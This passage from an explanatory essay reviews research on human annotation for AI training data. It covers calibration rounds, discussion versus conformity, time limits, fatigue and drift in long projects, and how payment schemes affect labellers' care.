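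Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest. But the experiment shows that three worked examples are very little training. Possibly no training would have worked, because feedback can only teach annotators to use the information in an item, and these passages may not have contained enough clues to their origin.

### Practice without feedback

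Annotators also get practice by doing the job, and a team might hope that experience alone will make them agree more. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who labelled 1,021 AI-generated dialogues showing attempts to influence adolescents. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen were non-experts (adolescents, parents and teachers). They marked which of 20 influence techniques each dialogue contained, such as flattery or making a large request so that a later, smaller one seems reasonable.

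Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and another 174 or 175 over the next two weeks. In the last week they labelled the original 30 again from scratch. Five people labelled each dialogue, and the repeated part covered 150 dialogues in all. The annotators were trained in the definitions beforehand and had a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues. The researchers used no dialogues as examples in that session, because they did not want to influence particular judgments, so the annotators got no feedback on specific items.

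Agreement hardly changed. The alphas in the table count overlapping sets of techniques as partial agreement. For example, if one annotator marks flattery and another marks flattery and labelling, their sets count as a half match.

| Group | Alpha between annotators, first time | Second time | Average retest alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
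| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |

The overall change was not statistically significant. The experts' rise of about 0.02 may be real, but the evidence for it is weak because each dialogue had only two expert labels.

Individual labels changed often even though the averages were stable. The annotators applied almost the same number of technique labels on both occasions, 1,821 and 1,816, but on average kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique. These changes did not bring them closer to agreement with each other. Their retest alpha of 0.442 was not far above their agreement with other people, so much of the disagreement came from inconsistency rather than settled differences in standards.

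Meanwhile, the annotators' average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and their confidence rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. As in Clark's experiment, confidence was a poor indicator of agreement.

Markiewicz and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that the annotators became more competent. Part of their evidence is that language models did slightly better with the later labels. With 30 labeled examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 when the labels came from the last week and 0.521 when they came from the first. But the score measured how well the model matched labels that the same people had made in the middle weeks, which, like the last week, came after the question session. The gain could reflect habits the annotators had picked up by then, whether or not those habits were good.

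The study had no known answers to check the labels against, so it can't show whether they became more accurate. It also had no group that received feedback on items, so it can't show how much feedback would have added. Practice without feedback is most useful as a baseline for judging calibration rounds. If alpha rises by 0.01 after a team runs them, it might have risen as much if the annotators had just kept working.

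### Adding context or adding rules

Before a team discusses its ratings, it should check whether the annotators have enough information to do so. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) divide uncertainty into ambiguity, where individual annotators are unsure how to rate an item, and disagreement, where annotators give different ratings even though each may be sure. Extra context should help with ambiguity, and a clearer rule should help with disagreement.

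To measure the two separately, Chen and Zhang asked each annotator for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap, but wide ranges overlap more by accident, so the measure subtracts the overlap to be expected from random placement:

agreement with another annotator = share of your range that theirs covers − width of their range

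Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, and you accept ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 while a colleague accepts 0.3 to 0.8. Their range covers half of yours, but it also spans half the scale, so your agreement with them is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, no better than chance. The item's disagreement score is the sum of each annotator's agreement with the others, averaged over annotators, with the sign reversed.

In the experiment, annotators rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. Three separate groups of 25 people worked on each task. One group saw only the items. Another also saw context, either a sentence using each word or the comment that the rated one replied to. The third group had extra guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their own disagreements. For word similarity, one guideline was to count antonyms such as "light" and "dark"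 as similar.

| Change from the plain items | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context: ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Discussion guidelines: disagreement on the most disputed tenth | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Context: disagreement over all items | +2.1% (not significant) | +3.5% (not significant) |
| Discussion guidelines: either measure over all items | No significant change | No significant change |

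The large reductions are on only five items per task, a tenth of the 50. Items with the most extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when measured again, even if nothing has changed. That can't easily explain the whole result, though. If it did, disagreement on the most disputed items should have fallen about as much with context as with the guidelines, but Chen and Zhang found no significant reduction with context.

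The guidelines' lack of an overall effect is more discouraging, because the new annotators rated the same items that had prompted the guidelines, where they should have helped most. Chen and Zhang suggest that many of the rules were too narrow or too vague to help elsewhere. A rule that condescending comments are likely to be toxic doesn't help two people who disagree about whether a comment is condescending. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines increased ambiguity, perhaps because they made annotators think of meanings they had not considered.

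Context can make an item less ambiguous by narrowing the question, much as a stipulated rule does. When a word had several meanings, the researchers chose one at random for the example sentence. For "tiger" and "feline", annotators read that someone was "a tiger on the tennis court". Narrowing the question is fine if the project wants to ask the narrower one.

### What discussion does to accuracy

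Discussion can improve the labels of the items people discuss. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) gave crowd workers two tasks: deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, using an official definition. Workers first labelled items alone. The system then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They discussed the item in a text chat over two sessions and voted again in private, with the option to vote that the item was "irresolvable".

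Two smaller comparison groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, and only one of them saw how others had voted. On the 25 sentences with known answers, the workers who had discussed them were significantly more accurate than they had been at first, and more accurate than either comparison group. Seeing the votes alone made no detectable difference, though that group had only 26 people.

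*Cicero* (2019) reports a larger gain from live argument. On a similar task, workers' average accuracy rose 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points under earlier systems that showed people general justifications. The preprint, *Cicero* (2018), explains that a worker's misconception may become clear only after several turns of conversation, which a single written argument doesn't allow. The researchers trained workers in how to argue as well as in the task.

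Schaekermann's groups were less likely to settle a disagreement through discussion if they attributed it to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. When they did settle one, they were more likely to reach the wrong answer if they thought the item needed expert knowledge. A team planning a calibration round can use this by asking annotators why they think they disagree and sending definition problems to whoever writes the guidelines.

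Neither study tested whether discussion makes annotators better at labelling new items alone; the gains were in the labels they had argued about. That may be enough for a project with a few hundred difficult items, since annotators can discuss every one. A project with a million comparisons needs discussion to improve how annotators label the items they haven't discussed, and there is much less evidence that it does.

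### Conformity or understanding

Annotators who discuss their labels may agree afterwards because they understand the task better, or because some of them gave way to a majority or a confident colleague. Both produce the same rise in agreement on the discussed items. The difference should show up elsewhere:

| Where to look | If annotators understand the task better | If they are conforming |
|---|---|---|
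| Labels they make alone on a new batch | Agreement rises | Agreement falls back |
| Gold items in that batch | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays the same |
| Discussed items on which a lone dissenter was right | The dissenter often persuades the others | The dissenter usually gives way |
| Separate groups that discussed the same items | The groups mostly reach the same label | Each group agrees internally, but the groups differ |
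| The rule each annotator cites | The rules match | The labels match but the rules often don't |

A team needs more than one of these checks, because annotators who have learned to guess what a dominant colleague would choose will agree on a new batch even when they label it alone. Comparing their labels with gold items would reveal this if the colleague is often wrong, and asking annotators for the rule behind each label might too.

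Schaekermann and colleagues looked for conformity directly. In groups that began split two against one, the majority's label won about half the time, which they take as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the remaining cases include groups that never agreed as well as groups in which the dissenter persuaded the others. The result would look the same if dissenters almost never persuaded anyone.

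A group can side with its majority most of the time without any conformity. Suppose each worker is independently right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. When three workers split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, so a group that always found the correct answer would side with its majority in 70% of these cases. It is more useful to compare how often groups side with majorities that were right and with majorities that were wrong. If workers were conforming, the two rates would be similar.

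The accuracy results are better evidence against conformity. Workers who saw the votes without discussing them could also have become more accurate by following the majority, which is often right, but they did not detectably improve. The discussion itself therefore seems to have helped. In their comments, some workers also said that colleagues had pointed out wrong assumptions they had made about a sentence.

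Groups whose members wrote about the same amount were less likely to reach agreement, and less likely to be correct when they did. Perhaps in the less equal groups, one person understood the definition and explained it to the others. Or the groups with equal participation may have had harder items, which gave everyone more to say.

This evidence on accuracy all comes from a task with known answers. A preference comparison often has none, so a team can't use gold items to tell whether an annotator who changed their vote was persuaded or worn down. If one annotator wants a short answer about the deposit and another wants a long one, an hour of discussion may well produce agreement, but the dataset will then record one preference instead of two. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that in subjective tasks people should defend their interpretations and change a label only under certain conditions,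 such as when someone points out a false assumption. A team can follow this advice by letting annotators mark an item as unresolved and keeping the labels they gave before the discussion. It can then use the discussion to correct misreadings and still count how many people wanted each answer.

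## Setting the time per item and the length of a session

Annotators who finish a calibration round with the same standards may not still share them five hours later. The team also has to decide how long annotators can spend on each item and how long they work before stopping, and both decisions can change the labels. Four effects are easy to mix up:

- Learning: annotators get better at the task with practice.
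- Fatigue: tired annotators apply the same standard less carefully, and recover after a rest.
- Drift: an annotator's standard shifts. Someone who began by marking answers inaccurate for any serious omission may start to let some omissions pass after seeing hundreds of worse answers, while reading as carefully as before.
- Haste: annotators skip part of the work because they have too little time or a reason to hurry, such as pay per item. This can affect the very first label of the day.

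| Effect | Speed | Agreement with others | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises quickly, then levels off | Rises if everyone learns the same standard | Higher between two late labels than between two early ones |
| Fatigue | Falls, or rises if the annotator starts to skim | Falls | Lower between two late labels than between two early ones |
| Drift | Little change | Falls if annotators drift apart | High when the repeats are close together, lower when they are far apart, with most changes in one direction |
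| Haste | High while the pressure lasts | Falls through slips, or rises through a common shortcut | Falls through slips, but stays high with a shortcut |

Labelling software records speed automatically, but speed is the least informative of the three measures. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites earlier findings that labelling time drops quickly and then flattens while the labels become more reliable. Annotators should speed up like this as they learn, but they could also do so because they have stopped reading properly. A slow annotator may be careful or distracted. When people labelled activities in videos at their own pace in *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), the time they took had a correlation of only 0.227 with the share of activities they found and 0.036 with the share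 of their labels that were right.

### Experiments with time limits

Experiments that impose a time limit are more useful, because the researchers, not the workers, set the time. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues argue in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that limits have "unexpected benefits" for the quality of labels. *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, gives the full results of the four experiments.

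Crowd workers in the United States and India read newspaper-style documents and rated how relevant each was to a search topic, on a four-level scale. The researchers combined the workers' ratings by majority vote and compared them with reference labels from an earlier project. Some workers had no time limit, while others had a maximum time but could move on sooner. In the last experiment, workers saw each document for a fixed time and couldn't move on early.

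| Time allowed | Kappa with the reference, US workers | Kappa with the reference, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A maximum time made almost no difference. The only large gain came when workers had to look at the document for exactly 30 seconds, which set a minimum as well as a maximum. Workers without a limit took a median of 13 seconds, and those who took less than about 5 seconds were among the least accurate. The benefit may have come from stopping people from rushing rather than from limiting their time. The gain is also uncertain because it appeared only among the US workers and the no-limit condition covered just 40 documents.

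The last experiment also tested how to divide a fixed budget of 150 seconds of work per document, with splits ranging from 25 quick workers to 3 slow ones. The final column shows the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between individual workers, with 1 being perfect agreement.

| Viewing time | Workers per document | Kappa with the reference, US | Kappa with the reference, India | Agreement between workers |
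|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 13.7 seconds | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 25 seconds | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 50 seconds | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Individual workers agreed most when they had 50 seconds, but the combined labels were most accurate at 25 to 30 seconds. Part of the reason is that a majority vote of three workers corrects fewer mistakes than a vote of five or six. When the researchers used three workers at every viewing time, accuracy rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off. A team that chose its time limit by agreement alone would have paid for 20 extra seconds per label and got slightly less accurate labels.

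### Labelling in a tenth of a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, went much further and told workers to expect mistakes. Workers watched a stream of images, each on screen for a tenth of a second, and pressed the space bar when they saw something such as a dog. People take nearly 0.4 seconds to react, so several more images appeared before they pressed the key. The researchers therefore showed each worker the images in a different random order and used all the key presses to estimate which images the workers had meant.

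The table compares three workers at their own pace with five fast workers (two fast workers for the articles). Precision is the share of flagged items that belonged to the category, and recall is the share of the category's items the workers found.

| Task | Seconds per item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.5 → 0.1 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1.7 → 0.1 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.83 |
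| People eating breakfast | 1.9 → 0.1 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 → 0.25 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.84 |
| Articles on a given topic | 14.3 → 2 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.81 |

The fast workers raised few extra false alarms but missed many more items. Those misses matter a great deal to a team looking for dangerous advice, but may not matter to a team collecting pictures of dogs, which can look through more pictures.

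Fast labeling also worked much better for some questions than others. When workers had to react to images without a dog, recall at a tenth of a second per image fell to 0.31, and they needed half a second to reach 0.90. People can notice a dog at a glance, but they have to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Checking that an AI answer contains no errors is much more like confirming that a dog is absent, since a mistake could be in any sentence.

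### Slips and shortcuts

Haste can raise or lower agreement, depending on whether annotators miss the same things. Suppose 10 of 100 images show people eating breakfast, and two hurried annotators each miss three of the ten but make no other errors, so each is 97% accurate. If they miss images independently, they will agree on about 96 of the 100, with a kappa of about 0.68. If they miss the same three, they will agree on all 100, with a kappa of 1.

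Krishna and colleagues found signs of both patterns. In the breakfast task, some workers reacted to bowls of cereal and others to eggs, which would lower agreement. But 72% of the images that workers missed across the image tasks were atypical examples of their category, which are easy for everyone to miss.

Shared misses also limit what a team gains by adding annotators. If each annotator finds a share r of the target items and they all miss items independently, then n annotators together will find:

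share found = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Sigurdsson and colleagues use this formula to argue for several quick, imperfect passes over each video. If each annotator finds 60% of the items (r = 0.6), three should find 94% between them, but only 60% if they all miss the same items. Repeated passes did help in the video task. Asking 52 questions after a single viewing found 76.7% of the activities and took about half as long as asking one question per viewing, which found 66.7%.

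A shortcut can do more damage in preference comparisons. In the deposit example, a 60–40 preference for the short answer gave 52% agreement. Suppose the time limit is so tight that nobody can finish the page-long answer, and 90% of annotators choose that answer because it looks thorough. Agreement rises to 82%, but the label mostly measures length. OpenAI's labelers may have taken a similar shortcut in 2019, when they saved time by checking for copying.

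The team can check whether a time limit leads annotators to use shortcuts by giving some annotators the same items with no limit. If the hurried annotators agree with each other more than the unhurried ones do, but rarely match the unhurried majority, they are probably using a shortcut. Gold items in which the longer answer is plainly worse would also show whether annotators are just choosing the longer answer.

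A sensible way to set a time limit is to let workers label a small set at their own pace, then shorten the time until precision begins to fall, as Krishna and colleagues did. A team comparing long answers should check accuracy separately on the longest ones, because a limit that is comfortable for a four-sentence answer may be too short for reading a full page. If the main problem is that workers barely look at the items, a minimum viewing time addresses it more directly than a maximum.

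### Falling agreement in sentiment projects

Time limits affect single items, but agreement can also decline over weeks of work. Muhammad and others labelled NaijaSenti, a set of tweets in four Nigerian languages, for sentiment. They reported that agreement fell visibly from batch to batch in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but did not investigate why. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, using a new dataset that includes the time of every label.

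Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and then worked through seven batches of 500. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance as the coefficient S does. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and the steepest fall was from 0.82 in the fourth batch to 0.64 in the fifth. With five labels, two annotators therefore agreed on about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

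The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's label for the same tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to tired or disengaged annotators and poor scheduling. They note that the fifth batch coincided with several university deadlines and the seventh with end-of-semester preparation. This is plausible, but fatigue is only one of several explanations for the figures.

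The effect of the gap is hard to separate from the effect of the batch, because the average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. Long gaps could therefore predict low agreement only because they were more common late in the project, when something else may have lowered agreement. Separating the two effects would require comparing short and long gaps within the same batch.

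The kappa of 0.98 is also suspiciously high. The annotators typically spent between 9 and 20 seconds on a tweet, so all three must have stayed within a few tweets of each other for some 900 tweets. People who work separately rarely stay that close together. They may have been sitting in the same room, where they could have talked even though the software hid their labels from each other. There is no direct evidence that they talked, but if they did, the falling kappa reflects the end of these joint sessions, and 0.65 is a better estimate of their independent agreement. The paper's advice to hold shared online sessions would then raise agreement without improving the labels.

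A change in the mix of labels could also explain the evidence of "autopilot" labelling. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two, but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. The final labels were roughly 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. A perfectly careful annotator who used them in those proportions on shuffled tweets would average runs of about 1.6. If a late batch were 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.8 without any loss of attention.

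The annotators sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement was stable, which suggests they were learning the task. Their speed had already levelled off when agreement fell sharply in the fifth batch. They also spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. This is evidence against haste as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out fatigue, because tired people can work slowly as well as quickly.

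Abdulmumin and colleagues checked whether later tweets might have been harder, and found that neither a tweet's length nor how clearly it was in Setswana made much difference to agreement. Those checks would miss irony, which the researchers think blurs the line between negative and neutral tweets. A more basic limitation is that the students did not relabel any tweets later, so the researchers can't tell whether each student had become inconsistent or had settled into a different standard from the others. They recommend that future projects have annotators label the same small set of items at the start of each batch, and report agreement for each batch. Reported alone, their overall kappa of 0.76 would have hidden the decline.

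### Accidental repeats and drift

Some old datasets contain unplanned repeats. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched for duplicate documents in collections from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines. The same person had usually judged the relevance of both copies, without being warned about the duplicate.

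Assessors gave the two copies of a document different labels in 15% to 24% of pairs, depending on the collection and the number of relevance levels. These figures exclude pairs in which both copies were labeled "not relevant", so the rate over all duplicates would be lower. The inconsistent pairs also tended to be further apart. In one collection of web pages, an average of 457 documents separated the inconsistent pairs, compared with 207 for the consistent ones. The difference was in the same direction in all five collections and was statistically significant in three.

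Drift would produce this pattern because an assessor's standard has more time to change between distant copies. Memory would too, because an assessor may recognise a document from ten minutes ago and repeat the label. Fatigue would as well, because the second of two distant copies usually comes late in the job. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by the distance between copies unless they also control where in the session each pair falls.

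### Why the busiest workers may look better

*Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts* (Good, Nanis and Su, 2014) found that workers who labeled the most items did better than the average worker, although they might be expected to do worse if fatigue were a serious problem. Workers on Mechanical Turk highlighted disease names in summaries of medical papers. The researchers scored them against expert annotations with the F score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.764 for all 145 workers and 0.791 for those who did 100 or more summaries.

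This doesn't show that doing more work made anyone better. Workers could stop whenever they liked, and people who are bad at a task may get frustrated and leave. Suppose ten workers start, five who steadily score 0.85 and five who steadily score 0.70, for an average of 0.775. If four of the stronger workers and one of the weaker ones are still there after 100 items, the average rises to 0.82 without anyone improving.

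The same process can hide fatigue. If tiredness lowered the score of each of the remaining five workers by 0.03, their average would still be 0.79, higher than the average of the original ten.

The system's rule for removing weak workers can't explain much of the difference, because it blocked only one person. The workers may have learned, since they got feedback on about a tenth of the summaries and could often see other people's annotations on the rest. The difference could also be due to chance. Only 23 workers did more than 100 summaries, and given the spread of their scores, their average has a standard error of about 0.016. The gap of 0.027 isn't much larger than that. Comparing each worker's early and late scores would prevent changes in who remains from affecting the result, but it would only cover workers who stay long enough to have late scores.

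### A test that can detect fatigue

Simulations are no substitute for testing people. In Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, for example, fatigue lowers the performance of simulated annotators by 2% or 4% because the simulation assumes it. A team that wants to know whether its own sessions are too long needs an experiment along these lines:

1. Annotators sign up for a session of fixed length and get paid for all of it, so that the weak or tired ones have less reason to leave. If some leave anyway, the team reports how many left each group.
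2. They begin with a few practice items that don't count.
3. Each annotator then gets the main items in a different random order, with gold items spread evenly through the session. Late items are then no harder on average than early ones.
4. Some items appear twice. For some pairs both copies come early, for others both come late with the same number of items in between, and for the rest one copy comes early and the other late.
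5. Halfway through, the team chooses half the annotators at random for a 20-minute break. The others carry on and take their break at the end.

The practice items matter because the first few labels can be unusually poor. Maddalena gave workers eight documents without a time limit, and each document appeared equally often in every position. For US workers, the kappa between individual ratings and the reference was 0.26 in the first position and averaged about 0.45 over the last three. For Indian workers, it was about 0.32 in both cases. Eight documents are too few to tire anybody, but in a longer session, a poor start like the US workers' could hide a later decline if the team only compared the first and second halves.

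Suppose both groups start with 86% accuracy on the gold items. In the last hour, accuracy is 79% for those who worked without a break and 85% for those who rested. In the group without a break, retest agreement is 88% for the early pairs and 78% for the late ones. This would be strong evidence of fatigue. Breaks were assigned at random, so the difference in accuracy can't be due to weaker workers leaving or harder items. The late pairs were no further apart than the early ones, so drift can't easily explain their lower agreement.

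Agreement between annotators should also fall over the session, mainly among people who didn't rest. Because each person sees the items in a different order, the team can check this by comparing pairs of people who both saw an item in the first hour with pairs who both saw it in the last hour.

Other results would suggest other causes. Close repeats may agree as often at the end of the session as at the start, while early and late copies of the same item get different labels. If nearly all of those changes are from "inaccurate" to "accurate", the annotators' standard has probably drifted, and another calibration round would help more than a break. If both groups speed up and lose accuracy only in the last ten minutes, they are probably hurrying to finish. If accuracy and late retest agreement both rise in both groups, the annotators are still learning, and the team should extend the training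 before it shortens the session.

Preference comparisons usually lack gold items, so the test has to rely more on repeated items and on agreement between annotators. Annotators may remember a striking pair of answers, though swapping the answers' positions the second time can make this less likely. Memory would still raise retest agreement somewhat, but it should do so about equally early and late in the session if the gap between the two showings is the same.

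To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%, the experiment needs about 900 gold labels per group from the period after the break. With 12 annotators in a group, that is 75 each. The actual number needed is higher, because labels from one person are not independent and a single careless annotator can shift a group's average. The test sessions should be as long as the ones the team plans to run, since a group that stays accurate for two hours may become less accurate by the eighth.

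## Choosing how, and how much, to pay

Pay can cause haste, since an annotator paid per item earns more by skimming. A team has to choose both the level of pay (how much an annotator earns for an hour of ordinary work) and the payment rule (what the annotator has to do to earn it). An annotator who labels 60 items an hour makes the same at $12 an hour as at 20 cents an item. If they double their speed, they still make $12 an hour under hourly pay but $24 under per-item pay.

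| Payment for | What it encourages | Likely effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Time worked | No hurry, but little extra effort either | Fewer slips from haste, but no protection against inattention |
| Items completed | Speed | Falls through slips, or rises through a common shortcut |
| Correct answers on gold items | Care, where care improves the answer | Rises where items have a correct answer |
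| Matching other annotators | Care, or guessing what the others will say | Rises either way |

Mechanical Turk pays per task. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that this encourages workers to be efficient but risks making them rush, and that some commercial labelling companies set hourly rates instead. OpenAI also paid an hourly wage for its summary comparisons.

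### Two experiments on bonuses

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) varied how much they paid Mechanical Turk workers and the rule for paying them. In their first experiment, 1,000 workers each proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. The researchers paid everyone a base of $0.50 and randomly assigned each worker to receive no bonus, a $1 bonus regardless of performance, or a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

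They also varied how certain the base payment was. On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can reject the work, for example after a failed attention check. The worker then gets nothing and their approval rating falls. Some workers in each bonus group were promised the base payment if they found at least one mistake, and the others had no such promise. The table shows the average number of mistakes found, compared with workers who had no bonus and no promise.

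| Bonus | No promise | Payment promised for one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | About 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | No significant difference from the same bonus without the promise |

Without the promise, both bonuses improved the work by the same amount, but the conditional one cost an average of $0.97 per worker, against $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. The gains were modest, with workers finding about one extra mistake out of 20. The evidence for them is also modest. On one-sided tests, the p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, were 0.042 for the conditional bonus and 0.036 for the unconditional one.

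In the second experiment, workers had a different task. They looked at 20 pairs of pictures and said whether each pair differed; half of the pairs were identical. Ho and colleagues recruited a pool of workers in advance and randomly assigned 200 of them to each of four conditions, because most workers would have picked the best-paid version if all four had been posted.

| Condition | Payment | Correct answers |
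|---|---|---|
| Low base | $0.50 | Baseline |
| High base | $1.50 | More than low base (p = 0.030) |
| Unexpected bonus | $0.50, plus $1 announced after the worker accepted | More than low base (p = 0.047) |
| Performance bonus | $0.50, plus $1 for getting 80% right | More than all three others (p < 0.005) |

This time the conditional bonus worked better than an equally large unconditional payment. It made little difference whether workers knew about the extra dollar before accepting the task, which is evidence against the idea that they worked harder out of gratitude for a surprise.

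### Fear of rejection

Higher pay with no conditions attached shouldn't make a purely self-interested worker more careful, because they get the money anyway. Ho and colleagues explain the result by arguing that workers never fully believe this. They fear that poor work will be rejected, so even a flat payment feels like payment for quality. In their model, a worker chooses the quality of work that maximises:

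expected gain = base × P(base, given quality) + bonus × P(bonus, given quality) − cost of that quality

The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker thinks the requester will accept careless work 80% of the time and careful work 95% of the time. With base pay of $0.50, being careful adds 15% of $0.50, or 7.5 cents, to the worker's expected pay. With base pay of $1.50, it adds 22.5 cents. If the worker needs at least 15 cents to justify the extra effort, they will be careful only at the higher base pay. If the requester promises to pay for work with one mistake, avoiding that mistake adds nothing to expected pay at either level.

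The model explains why workers found fewer mistakes when they had the promise, but it is less convincing on why higher pay helped. The differences in the first table suggest that workers who had the promise still found about 1.5 more mistakes when everyone got the extra dollar, even though they had no rejection to fear. They may not have believed the promise. Or people may work harder for someone who pays decently, whether or not the pay surprises them, and the second experiment can't rule that out.

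The terms and size of the bonus also mattered. In further proofreading tests, bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found led to similar gains of 1.1 and 1.2 mistakes, though the evidence for the first gain was weaker (p = 0.082). Requiring 100% gave no significant gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, even though 5 was 25% of the total of 20. They didn't know the total, so the percentage may have sounded more demanding. A 5-cent bonus did not improve the work, but each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found.

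### Whether pay raises quantity or quality

In two earlier experiments on the same platform, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They suggest that workers treat the offered price as an anchor. Better-paid workers thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. Paying by quota, where workers earn money for finishing a set amount, produced better work for less money than paying an equivalent rate per item.

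Two differences between the studies may reconcile their results. Mason and Watts let people choose how many tasks to do, so workers could respond to better pay by doing more tasks. Ho and colleagues gave each proofreader one article, so extra effort could go only into doing it well. They also point out that Mason and Watts gave workers extra instructions, which may have made clear how good the work had to be and so removed the reason to do better work just to be safe.

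The size of the bonus explains some other disappointing results. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that most incentive schemes had weak effects on a content-analysis task, but Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses in that study were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun) found that the size of a performance bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. However, the smallest bonus was four times the base payment and every group was offered one, so all the workers may have been trying hard. When the bonus changed between two similar tasks, quality and effort rose and fell with it, which fits the anchoring idea.

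Money also can't buy quality that effort won't produce. Ho and colleagues tried performance bonuses on two more tasks:

- Handwriting: workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the words correctly, so they had little room to improve. On the harder of two images, the bonus group scored 93.5% and the others 92.3% (p = 0.055).
- Speech in heavy accents: workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but three different bonuses made no significant difference. People who can't make out a word won't hear it better for a dollar.

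Workers who spent longer on these two tasks did no better. In the proofreading task, by contrast, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest running a small pilot at a flat rate and checking whether slower workers do better before paying bonuses. The pilot is cheap but not conclusive, since slow workers may also be more conscientious or more skilled. For preference comparisons, whether extra effort helps probably varies by item. It helps an annotator find a wrong deadline in the page-long answer about the deposit, but it won't settle whether a tenant would rather have four sentences or a page.

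### Telling workers what the work is for

Money isn't the only thing that affects effort. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. They paid 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop whenever they liked. One group was told that it was marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and was thanked for helping. A second group marked "objects of interest" with no explanation. A third group also got no explanation, and was told that its labels would be thrown away.

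| Group | Finished at least one image | Finished five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose explained | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| No explanation | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| Labels thrown away | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

People did more work for slightly less money per hour when the purpose was explained to them, but the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The warning lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points without significantly changing how many images people labelled. The true drop may be larger, because more people in the warned group left before finishing an image, and they were probably the least careful.

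The warning may have worked by removing the fear of rejection rather than by making the task feel less meaningful. The third group knew that nobody would check their labels, but they did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the second group did.
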